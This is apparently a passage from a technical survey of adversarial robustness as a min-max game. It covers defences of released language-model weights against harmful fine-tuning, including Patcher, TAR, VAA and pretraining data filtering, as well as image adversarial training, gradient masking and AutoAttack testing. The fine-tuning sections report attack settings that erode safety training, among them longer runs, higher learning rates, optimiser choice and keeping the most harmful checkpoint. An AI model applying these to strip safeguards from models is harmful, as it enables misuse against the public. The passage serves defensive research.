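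In the main test, an attacker fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 maths problems. Averaged over three benchmarks, the attacker's success rate was 51.1% after ordinary safety training and 20.9% with Patcher. When the harmful examples came from a less familiar source, the rates were 57.5% and 48.1%.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on which language model judges the answers. The figures above come from one judge. With four others, the attack success rate was only 13.5% to 21.6% after ordinary safety training and 10.2% to 16.9% with Patcher. Patcher still did better with every judge, but it reduced the rate by about a quarter instead of 59%.

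Patcher also remained sensitive to the attacker's settings. When the attacker used a learning rate five times higher than in the simulated attacks, the attack's success rate rose to 64.4%, compared with 79.9% for ordinary safety training. The researchers suggest simulating attacks with a wider range of learning rates and optimisers, which would again lengthen the defender's list.

### Attackers who keep training

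The defender must choose a simulated attack before release, but the attacker decides afterwards how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues tested whether defences withstand an attacker who keeps training. They applied six defences to four models with 7 to 8 billion weights and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. They ran each attack for 3,375 steps and took measurements at 21 points.

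All 72 runs left the model more harmful than it was at release. The average increase was 0.372 on the 0-to-1 scale, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences had almost no effect on harmfulness by the end of the run. The six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

The exception was the Zephyr model defended with VAA, whose harmfulness never rose above 0.069. But it started with 42.5% accuracy on general questions, compared with 66.4% for undefended Zephyr. Another model defended with VAA reached a peak harmfulness of 0.363 during the attack and fell to 0.241 by the end, while its general accuracy dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%. An attacker can save copies of the model during the run and keep the most useful one, so the last measurement isn't always the worst case.

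Zloczower and colleagues attribute the erosion to the defences' assumptions about the attacker. Most of the fifteen protect the model against small changes in its weights or internal signals, or against a short simulated attack. With enough training, the weights leave the region the defence covers. Similarly, in the quadratic example, more of the defender's change survives a short run than a long one. But the experiment used one random seed per run and a single set of harmful examples, and TAR was not among the six defences tested.

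TAR's own tests show a similar limit. Its resistance was consistent for 500 steps of fine-tuning, but at 1,000 steps it depended on the order of the attacker's examples. Tamirisa and colleagues initially missed this because a software default overrode their random seeds, so the test attacks used only orders that had already occurred in training. They found the error after other researchers reported that changing the order weakened the defence.

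### The attacker's optimiser

The choice of optimiser can matter as much as the number of steps. In the Patcher experiments, switching the attacker to Muon, an optimiser that adjusts whole weight matrices together, lowered its success rate to 4.0%, compared with 44.9% for another common optimiser. The 4.0% rate is weak evidence that Patcher works, because the Muon attack succeeded only 7.1% of the time even against ordinary safety training.

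The Muon attack on Patcher may have been weak because fine-tuning works less well when its optimiser differs from the one used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained most of their models with Muon and found that an attacker using the more common AdamW made slower progress, though they gave no figure for the difference. An unsuitable learning rate could also explain the weak attack, because a good rate for one optimiser can be far too low for another.

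A test with a badly matched optimiser can therefore make any model look durable, even one without a defence. Glarou and Jaggi avoided this by giving the attacker the same optimiser as in pretraining and searching for the learning rate and warm-up schedule that made the attack fastest on each model. This search is again a maximum over a list of attacks, with speed as the measure.

### Leaving the knowledge out

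A developer can also remove dangerous material from the data before pretraining. This defence does not simulate an attacker, so it cannot overfit to a list of attacks. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), cited by Glarou and Jaggi, found that filtering out text related to biological threats can remain effective under extensive fine-tuning. Filtering is better suited to keeping specialist knowledge out of a model than to making it refuse harmful requests, because a model may not need particular documents to comply with such requests.

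Glarou and Jaggi tested whether the removed documents could add further protection, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of a collection of educational web pages and pretrained models on the rest. Their method, DETER, added a step of gradient *ascent* every fifty pretraining steps on the most clearly medical of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. This doesn't simulate an attacker either, since the ascent acts on the model's current weights, not fine-tuned ones.

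The attacker then fine-tuned each model on medical research papers. The table shows how many tokens, in millions, each model needed to reach the same loss on such papers as a model pretrained without filtering.

| Model size (weights) | Filtering | Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
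| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, the attacker needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning against DETER as against filtering alone, and DETER had little effect on the model's loss on other text. But this was still only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. The attacker used about 41,000 tokens per step, so the fine-tuning took about 51 steps.

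Filtering looks much weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the measure may exaggerate the weakness. Before the attack, the largest filtered model's loss on medical papers was only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's, so the attack had only a small gap to close. Some of the quick recovery could also come from learning the style of research papers. At 521 million weights, the filtered and DETER models still did considerably worse than the unfiltered model on medical questions when they matched its loss on papers. An attacker who wants a model that can answer questions would need to train for longer.

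### Altering data so that no learner can use it

The same mathematics applies when the person being protected owns data and the opponent is whoever trains on it. Suppose a photographer publishes pictures with small changes $\delta$, hoping that a network trained on them will do badly on ordinary pictures. Let $A_i(\delta)$ be the weights that learning algorithm $i$ reaches from the altered pictures, and let $f(w)$ be the accuracy of those weights on unaltered ones. The photographer's problem is

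$$\min_{\delta\in S}\max_{1\le i\le k} f(A_i(\delta)),$$

where $S$ contains the changes that are too small to spoil the pictures.

As with released weights, the partial gradient is zero and every signal passes through a training run. But the learner starts from weights the photographer doesn't control, so the run's sensitivity to $\delta$ builds up from zero.

The maximum matters here because different learners use different information. A supervised learner predicts labels, so if every cat picture carries one faint pattern and every dog picture another, it can rely on the patterns and fail on pictures without them. A contrastive learner uses no labels. It learns to give similar internal representations to two altered versions of the same picture, such as two crops, and different representations to different pictures. A pattern shared by all the cat pictures doesn't help it tell them apart,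 so it may still learn from what the pictures show. A pattern unique to each picture could give the contrastive learner a shortcut, but it gives the supervised learner none that carries over to other pictures of the same class. As with image attacks, an average over the learners could look good even if one of them still learned well.

The training-data attack of Engstrom and colleagues, described earlier, used gradients through a training run to find damaging changes to data, but it targeted only one training procedure. Covering several learners would require differentiating through several complete training runs, or approximating them. The photographer also can't withdraw pictures that others have copied, so the protection has to work against learning algorithms that don't exist yet.

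## Does robustness to the listed algorithms hold against an attacker who adapts?

The guarantees proved by Fiez and colleagues assume that the defender knows every algorithm the attacker will run, with random restarts counted as extra algorithms. An adaptive attacker studies the finished model and then designs an attack that may not be on the defender's list. In general, the theorems don't limit the loss from such an attack, but their assumptions imply a limit if the new attack returns nearly the same reply as a listed one.

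### When a new attack resembles a listed one

Let $B$ be the new attack, and suppose that at the released parameters $x$ its reply lies within a distance $\delta$ of some listed reply $A_i(x)$. Fiez and colleagues assume that $f$ is $G$-Lipschitz, so moving the reply by $\delta$ changes the loss by at most $G\delta$. Therefore

$$f(x,B(x))\ \le\ f(x,A_i(x))+G\delta\ \le\ g(x)+G\delta.$$

If a most damaging reply lies within $\delta$ of a listed one, the true worst case $\phi(x)$ is also at most $g(x)+G\delta$. The bound improves when the listed attack is at a local maximum in the interior of the allowed set, because the slope in $y$ is zero there. If $f$ is also smooth with constant $L$, the extra loss is at most $\tfrac12L\delta^2$.

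With images, $\delta$ is usually too large for the bound to be useful. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Suppose two attacks each move every value up or down by 8/255 and disagree about the direction for half of them. Their replies are then 2.46 apart. Every allowed change has length at most 1.74, so if one such change raises the loss from 0 to 1, $G$ must be at least $1/1.74\approx0.57$. The bound then allows the new attack to cause at least 1.4 more loss than the listed one, which is more than the entire rise from 0 to 1. If the attacks disagree on only 1% of the values, the bound still allows at least 0.2 more loss, and $G$ may be much larger than 0.57.

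Adding more replies doesn't help much, because the number needed to cover the allowed set grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, as it did for sampled replies. Covering a $d$-dimensional ball even to within half its radius takes at least $2^d$ replies, since each covers at most a fraction $2^{-d}$ of the volume.

Closeness is enough for robustness to carry over, but robustness can also carry over without it. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack 100,000 times and reached many different points with nearly equal losses, and the MNIST network of Fiez and colleagues resisted several attacks it hadn't been trained on. Testing is therefore needed to find out whether robustness carries over, but a test can mislead if training has changed how well the attacks search.

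### Training can make the attack fail

As the earlier worked example showed, a defender can lower the toolkit objective by moving to a point where the listed attacks search badly. The same thing can decide a choice between two models. Suppose the attacker chooses $y$ between 0 and 1, and the defender chooses between these:

- Model a has loss $y/2$.
- Model b has loss 0 up to $y=1/2$ and $(2y-1)^2$ after that, so its loss rises to 1 at $y=1$.

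Gradient ascent from $y=0$ climbs to $y=1$ on model a and finds a loss of 0.5. On model b the slope at the start is zero, so the attack never moves and finds a loss of 0. Training therefore selects b, although b's worst-case loss is 1, twice a's. Both losses are smooth, so requiring smoothness doesn't prevent training from selecting the worse model.

Gradient descent can lead a defender straight to b. Let $x$ between 0 and 1 blend the two models, with loss $(1-x)$ times a's plus $x$ times b's, and let the attack take one ascent step of size 1 from $y=0$. The slope there is $(1-x)/2$, so the reply is $A(x)=(1-x)/2$. This never exceeds 1/2, so b's part of the loss stays at zero and

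$$g(x)=\frac{(1-x)^2}4,\qquad \phi(x)=\frac{1+x}2.$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the loss under the attack, $g$, falls from 0.25 to 0 while the true worst case rises from 0.5 to 1. The partial gradient is $-(1-x)/4$ and the total gradient is $-(1-x)/2$, so both push $x$ towards 1, and the total gradient pushes twice as hard. Half of the total gradient comes from the reply getting smaller, so the defender gains by weakening the search. Differentiating through the attack gives the correct gradient of $g$, but $g$ is the wrong objective here because lowering it raises the true worst case.

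*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) identified this problem in training against one-step attacks. If the network is flexible enough, the training objective has at least two kinds of global minimum. In one, no damaging change exists near the image. In the other, which the paper calls degenerate, damaging changes exist but the one-step attack doesn't find them. The experiments pointed to the degenerate kind. Attacks on the trained networks produced images that even undefended networks classified easily, so training had weakened the images the attack produced instead of making the networks resistant to it.

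This is gradient masking again, and *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes how it arises with one-step attacks. Early in training, one-step and multi-step attacks raise the loss by similar amounts. Later the loss surface becomes sharply curved near the training images, so the slope at the image no longer predicts the loss after a full-sized step. A multi-step attack still finds damaging changes because it measures the slope again after each small step. A widening gap between the one-step and multi-step losses during training is therefore a warning sign of gradient masking.

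Within a few passes over the data, accuracy against multi-step attacks can fall to 0% while accuracy against the attack used in training climbs. *SORA* (2026) calls this catastrophic overfitting and lists many proposed remedies. In one CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023), a network trained on one-step attacks ended with 75.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 94.2% on images altered by the one-step attack, so the attack was making the images easier to classify. Under a stronger gradient attack, accuracy was 0.0%. An earlier copy of the network, saved when it did best on held-out images, had 41.6% accuracy under the stronger attack.

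### Restarts, variety and a growing list

Random restarts fix the two-model example. If ascent starts at a random point between 0 and 1, half of the starts on model b lie above $y=1/2$ and climb to a loss of 1. The best of $n$ starts has an expected loss of $1-2^{-n}$ on b and 0.5 on a. The expected losses are therefore equal with one random start, and with two or more, training prefers a. *SORA* cites earlier work reporting that adding random starts to one-step training can prevent catastrophic overfitting in practice.

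Restarts work less well when few starting points lead to the peak. If an attack has to start in the upper half of the range in each of 20 coordinates, only about one random start in a million succeeds.

A more varied set of attacks can include some that don't use the model's gradients. Uesato and colleagues used one that compares the loss at pairs of points some distance apart, so it can still work when the loss is flat in a small region around the image. Tramèr and Boneh also needed a gradient-free attack to expose the gradient masking in their MNIST networks.

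The defender can also train on attacks computed on other models. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) lists this and multi-step attacks as the two proposed remedies for the degenerate minimum. An attack computed on a fixed model doesn't change as the defender trains, so the defender can't lower the loss by spoiling the search. In the two-model example, ascent on model a returns $y=1$, which causes a loss of 1 on b. However, the attack isn't tailored to the model being trained. Uesato and colleagues warn that such attacks succeed only if the two models are similar enough, so resisting them may be little evidence of robustness to other attacks.

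The defender can also keep adding attacks to the list. After each round of training, someone searches for an attack that causes more loss than any on the list, and the defender adds it and trains again. Suppose the search is exact, the defender finds the global minimum of $g$ each time, and the process stops when no attack causes over $r$ more loss than the worst one listed. Then the final model $x$ satisfies $\phi(x)\le g(x)+r$. The minimum of $g$ is never above the minimum of $\phi$, so the model's true worst-case loss is within $r$ of the lowest achievable.

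If the defender adds fixed replies, the process also has to end. A new reply that causes at least $r$ more loss than every listed reply must be at least $r/G$ away from all of them, and a bounded set can contain only finitely many replies that far apart. But their number can grow exponentially with the dimension, for the same reason that covering the set is hard. If the defender adds algorithms instead, their replies change with the model, so this argument no longer guarantees that the process ends.

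In practice the search isn't exact. When it finds nothing new, the defender learns only that this search failed on this model.

### Testing against the best of several attacks

The safest way to test a finished model is to run many different attacks and keep the attacker's best result. For years most researchers tested far less thoroughly. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that other researchers quickly showed most papers proposing defences to be incorrect, and they blamed much of this on the difficulty of testing.

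In early examples from Uesato and colleagues, stronger attacks reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, from 75% to below 10%, and that of an ImageNet defence that relied on randomness from 36% to below 1%. The same methods did no better than ordinary gradient ascent against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which had 47% accuracy in the original style of test.

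Croce and Hein made such testing routine in 2020 with AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks described earlier. They ran it on 49 published models that used no randomness, and it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight of those. For the one exception, the two accuracies differed by 0.03 points, and the original paper had tested the model with 180 restarts.

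The table shows why testing a defence against one attack isn't enough. It gives the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 defences that other groups published in 2020, under each of AutoAttack's four attacks and then under all four together.

| Defence | Ascent on the training loss | Ascent towards chosen wrong classes | Smallest damaging change | Random search | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
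| Pang and colleagues | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |

An attack that uses gradient ascent on cross-entropy, the usual training loss, can fail when the model is very confident, because the loss becomes flat. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by 1,000 leaves its decisions unchanged, but it can push the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein therefore added a loss that divides one difference between scores by another, so the factor of 1,000 cancels. Raina and colleagues' miscalibrated text classifiers appeared robust for a similar reason.

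Multi-step adversarial training held up much better in these tests than most other defences. The accuracy under attack of Mądry and colleagues' network fell only from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%, and the most robust models in the comparison all used variations of this method. So robustness to one strong attack carried over to several attacks that the network hadn't trained on, at least with the same limit on changes to the image. It carries over much less well to other kinds of change, as the experiments with three norms showed.

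A mathematical proof can show that an attack's result is close to the true worst case. For one MNIST network, a separate verification method proved that at least 93.32% of test images are still classified correctly under every allowed change, and AutoAttack left 93.96% correctly classified. The true worst-case accuracy lies between these two figures. Few networks have a proof this tight, so for most of them AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

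Croce and Hein called AutoAttack a minimal test, and later attacks did succeed on images where it had failed. AutoAttack's targeted attacks try to get an image classified as one of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) pointed out that the class with the second-highest score isn't always the easiest to reach. A class 1 point behind the top score needs a change of size 1 if the gap closes by 1 point per unit of change to the image. A class 2 points behind needs a change of only 0.5 if its gap closes by 4 points per unit.

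Their attack ranks classes by this ratio. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it broke every image that AutoAttack broke and several more. In one ImageNet example, it succeeded with the class that had the 52nd-highest score. It was also about five times faster than AutoAttack, because it runs only one kind of attack.

Testing in 2026 still builds on AutoAttack's parts. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) presents a faster way to combine two of its loss functions. On one CIFAR-100 network, accuracy was 44.1% under ascent on cross-entropy and 38.8% under the much slower targeted attack. The new version reduced accuracy to 38.9% in about a sixth of the targeted attack's running time. The choice of loss function alone can therefore change the measured accuracy by about five points, even on a network with strong adversarial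 training.

The public leaderboard RobustBench records each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved against it. The lowest accuracy can fall whenever somebody invents a better attack. This is the closest thing in practice to testing against a toolkit that keeps growing, although the defender has already finished training. By 2022 the leaderboard covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), which also proposes choosing the combination of attacks automatically.

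The same problem has reappeared with language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that attackers who adapt to a defence and search hard enough can overcome most of the recent defences, including many that looked almost perfect in their original tests. Defences against fine-tuning similarly weaken when the attacker trains for longer than the defender simulated.

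### What should the attacker maximise?

So far the defender and attacker have used the same loss. Robey and colleagues argue that this is a mistake in image classification, because an attacker wants the classifier to be wrong, and a high training loss doesn't guarantee a misclassification.

Suppose a classifier has ten classes and the attacker has two possible replies. The first reply gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability, which is 2.21 for the first reply and 0.71 for the second. An attacker who maximises the loss therefore picks the first reply, which the classifier still gets right, even though the second would have fooled it.

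Classification error only takes the values 0 and 1, so it has no useful slope to follow. Robey and colleagues replace it with a difference of scores. If $z_j$ is the network's score for class $j$ and $c$ is the correct class, let

$$M_j(\delta)=z_j(u+\delta)-z_c(u+\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is again the change to the image $u$. The classifier is wrong when some $M_j$ is positive, so a damaging change exists exactly when

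$$\max_{j\ne c}\ \max_{\delta\in S}\ M_j(\delta)>0.$$

(At zero, the outcome depends on how the classifier breaks ties.) The attacker can run one search for each wrong class and keep the best result, which is another toolkit, with nine algorithms for CIFAR-10. The defender then minimises cross-entropy on the image the attacker picked. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the players now optimise different quantities.

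The size of the mismatch depends on the number of classes $K$. Cross-entropy equals $\ln(1+\sum_{j\ne c}e^{M_j})$. If no wrong class is ahead, every $M_j$ is at most 0 and the loss is at most $\ln K$. If one is ahead, the loss is above $\ln2$. With ten classes, any reply with a loss above 2.30 fools the classifier, and any reply below 0.69 doesn't. Maximising cross-entropy exactly can pick the wrong reply only if the highest reachable loss lies between these values. This range disappears with two classes and extends up to 6.91 with 1,000. Real attacks also don't reach the maximum and suffer from vanishing gradients, so the choice of loss can matter outside this range too.

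Robey and colleagues tested their "best targeted attack" (BETA) on nine of the strongest CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, with 30 steps per class and no restarts. The models' accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 points higher under BETA than under AutoAttack, so BETA was slightly weaker on every model, but it used much less computation. The targeted part of AutoAttack, also limited to 30 steps, did as well as BETA or slightly better on all nine. The results support searching each wrong class separately, but they don't show that BETA's score difference is the best one to use.

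They also trained networks against BETA. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of each network's best and last saved copies. The stronger attack is AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of gradient ascent.

| Training attack | Unaltered, best | Unaltered, last | Stronger attack, best | Stronger attack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps on cross-entropy | 83.7 | 83.2 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| BETA, ten steps per class | 85.4 | 85.3 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
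| BETA, twenty steps per class | 82.1 | 81.7 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

At their best checkpoints, the networks were about equally robust, but the one trained on cross-entropy attacks lost robustness late in training, while the BETA networks lost hardly any. Robey and colleagues attribute this decline, known as robust overfitting, to using the wrong loss for the attacker. A simpler explanation for part of BETA's benefit may be that it searches more. With nine wrong classes, ten-step BETA takes 90 attack steps per image, compared with 10 for the ordinary method.

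The theory of Fiez and colleagues also doesn't cover this change, since they leave non-zero-sum games to future work. Suppose that attacks on two wrong classes both reach a lead of 0.5. The cross-entropy is 0.97 after the first attack, which leaves the other wrong class far behind, and 1.46 after the second, which gives both wrong classes a lead of 0.5. A tiny change in the weights can switch the attacker from one attack to the other, making the defender's loss jump between these two values. A maximum of the defender's own losses can't jump like this if each of them is smooth.

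BETA doesn't remove the original objection either. Each search still follows gradients from a starting point, so training can favour networks whose scores are flat at that point.

### Hedging against a wrong model of the attacker

A defender who knows all the attacker's options can still be wrong about how the attacker chooses among them. In a zero-sum game, it doesn't matter how the attacker breaks ties, because options that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. In other games, the attacker may be indifferent between two options that have very different consequences for the defender.

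*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a model of network security. The defender chooses the probability of placing a decoy on each machine, and the attacker sees these probabilities and picks a target. The standard solution assumes that the attacker always picks the best target and breaks ties in the defender's favour. If two targets tie for best and give the defender $-76$ and $-78$, the standard calculation uses $-76$. The defender actually gets $-77$ on average if the attacker picks between them at random, and $-78$ if the attacker is hostile.

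They replaced this attacker with one who makes mistakes. If $U_j$ is the attacker's expected payoff from target $j$, the probability of choosing it is

$$\frac{e^{\lambda U_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}},$$

where $\lambda$ is now a single number that measures how reliably the attacker picks the best option. At $\lambda=0$ the choice is completely random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches a perfect choice. Targets with equal payoffs get equal probabilities at every $\lambda$, so the defender has to plan for the average over a tie instead of its best case.

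On a network of 16 machines, the standard solution left five targets exactly tied. Its predicted payoff for the defender was $-76.92$, but the actual payoff was about $-77.45$ against attackers who made mistakes. The hedged solution used almost the same machines with slightly different probabilities. It did better in all 36 combinations of assumed and actual $\lambda$, by between 0.03 and 0.49. It also did better in the other 108 comparisons, which used a smaller network or an older scoring system for vulnerabilities. In one of those games, the standard solution's predicted payoff was $-63.1$, but the actual payoff was about $-80$.

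Rahman and colleagues then tested a single hedged strategy, tuned for $\lambda=2$, against 18 attackers, many of whom followed different decision rules. It beat the standard solution against 12 attackers and roughly tied with it against two. The largest gain, 1.08, came against an attacker who broke near-ties in the way that hurt the defender most. Against the other four, it did worse than the standard solution by 0.12 to 0.24. Those attackers put most or all of their probability on the single best target, which is close to what the standard solution assumes.

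The hedge has little downside, but its gain in the main game is also small, at most about 0.6% of the payoff in the 36 comparisons. The paper's most prominent gains, 46% to 175%, come from a separate test that rescaled the payoffs for each setting, so they don't apply to the main game.

All the attackers in these tests chose from the same 16 machines, all of which the defender had listed. Planning for mistakes and unfavourable ties protects against a wrong guess about how the attacker will choose from that list, but not against an attack on a target the defender left off it.
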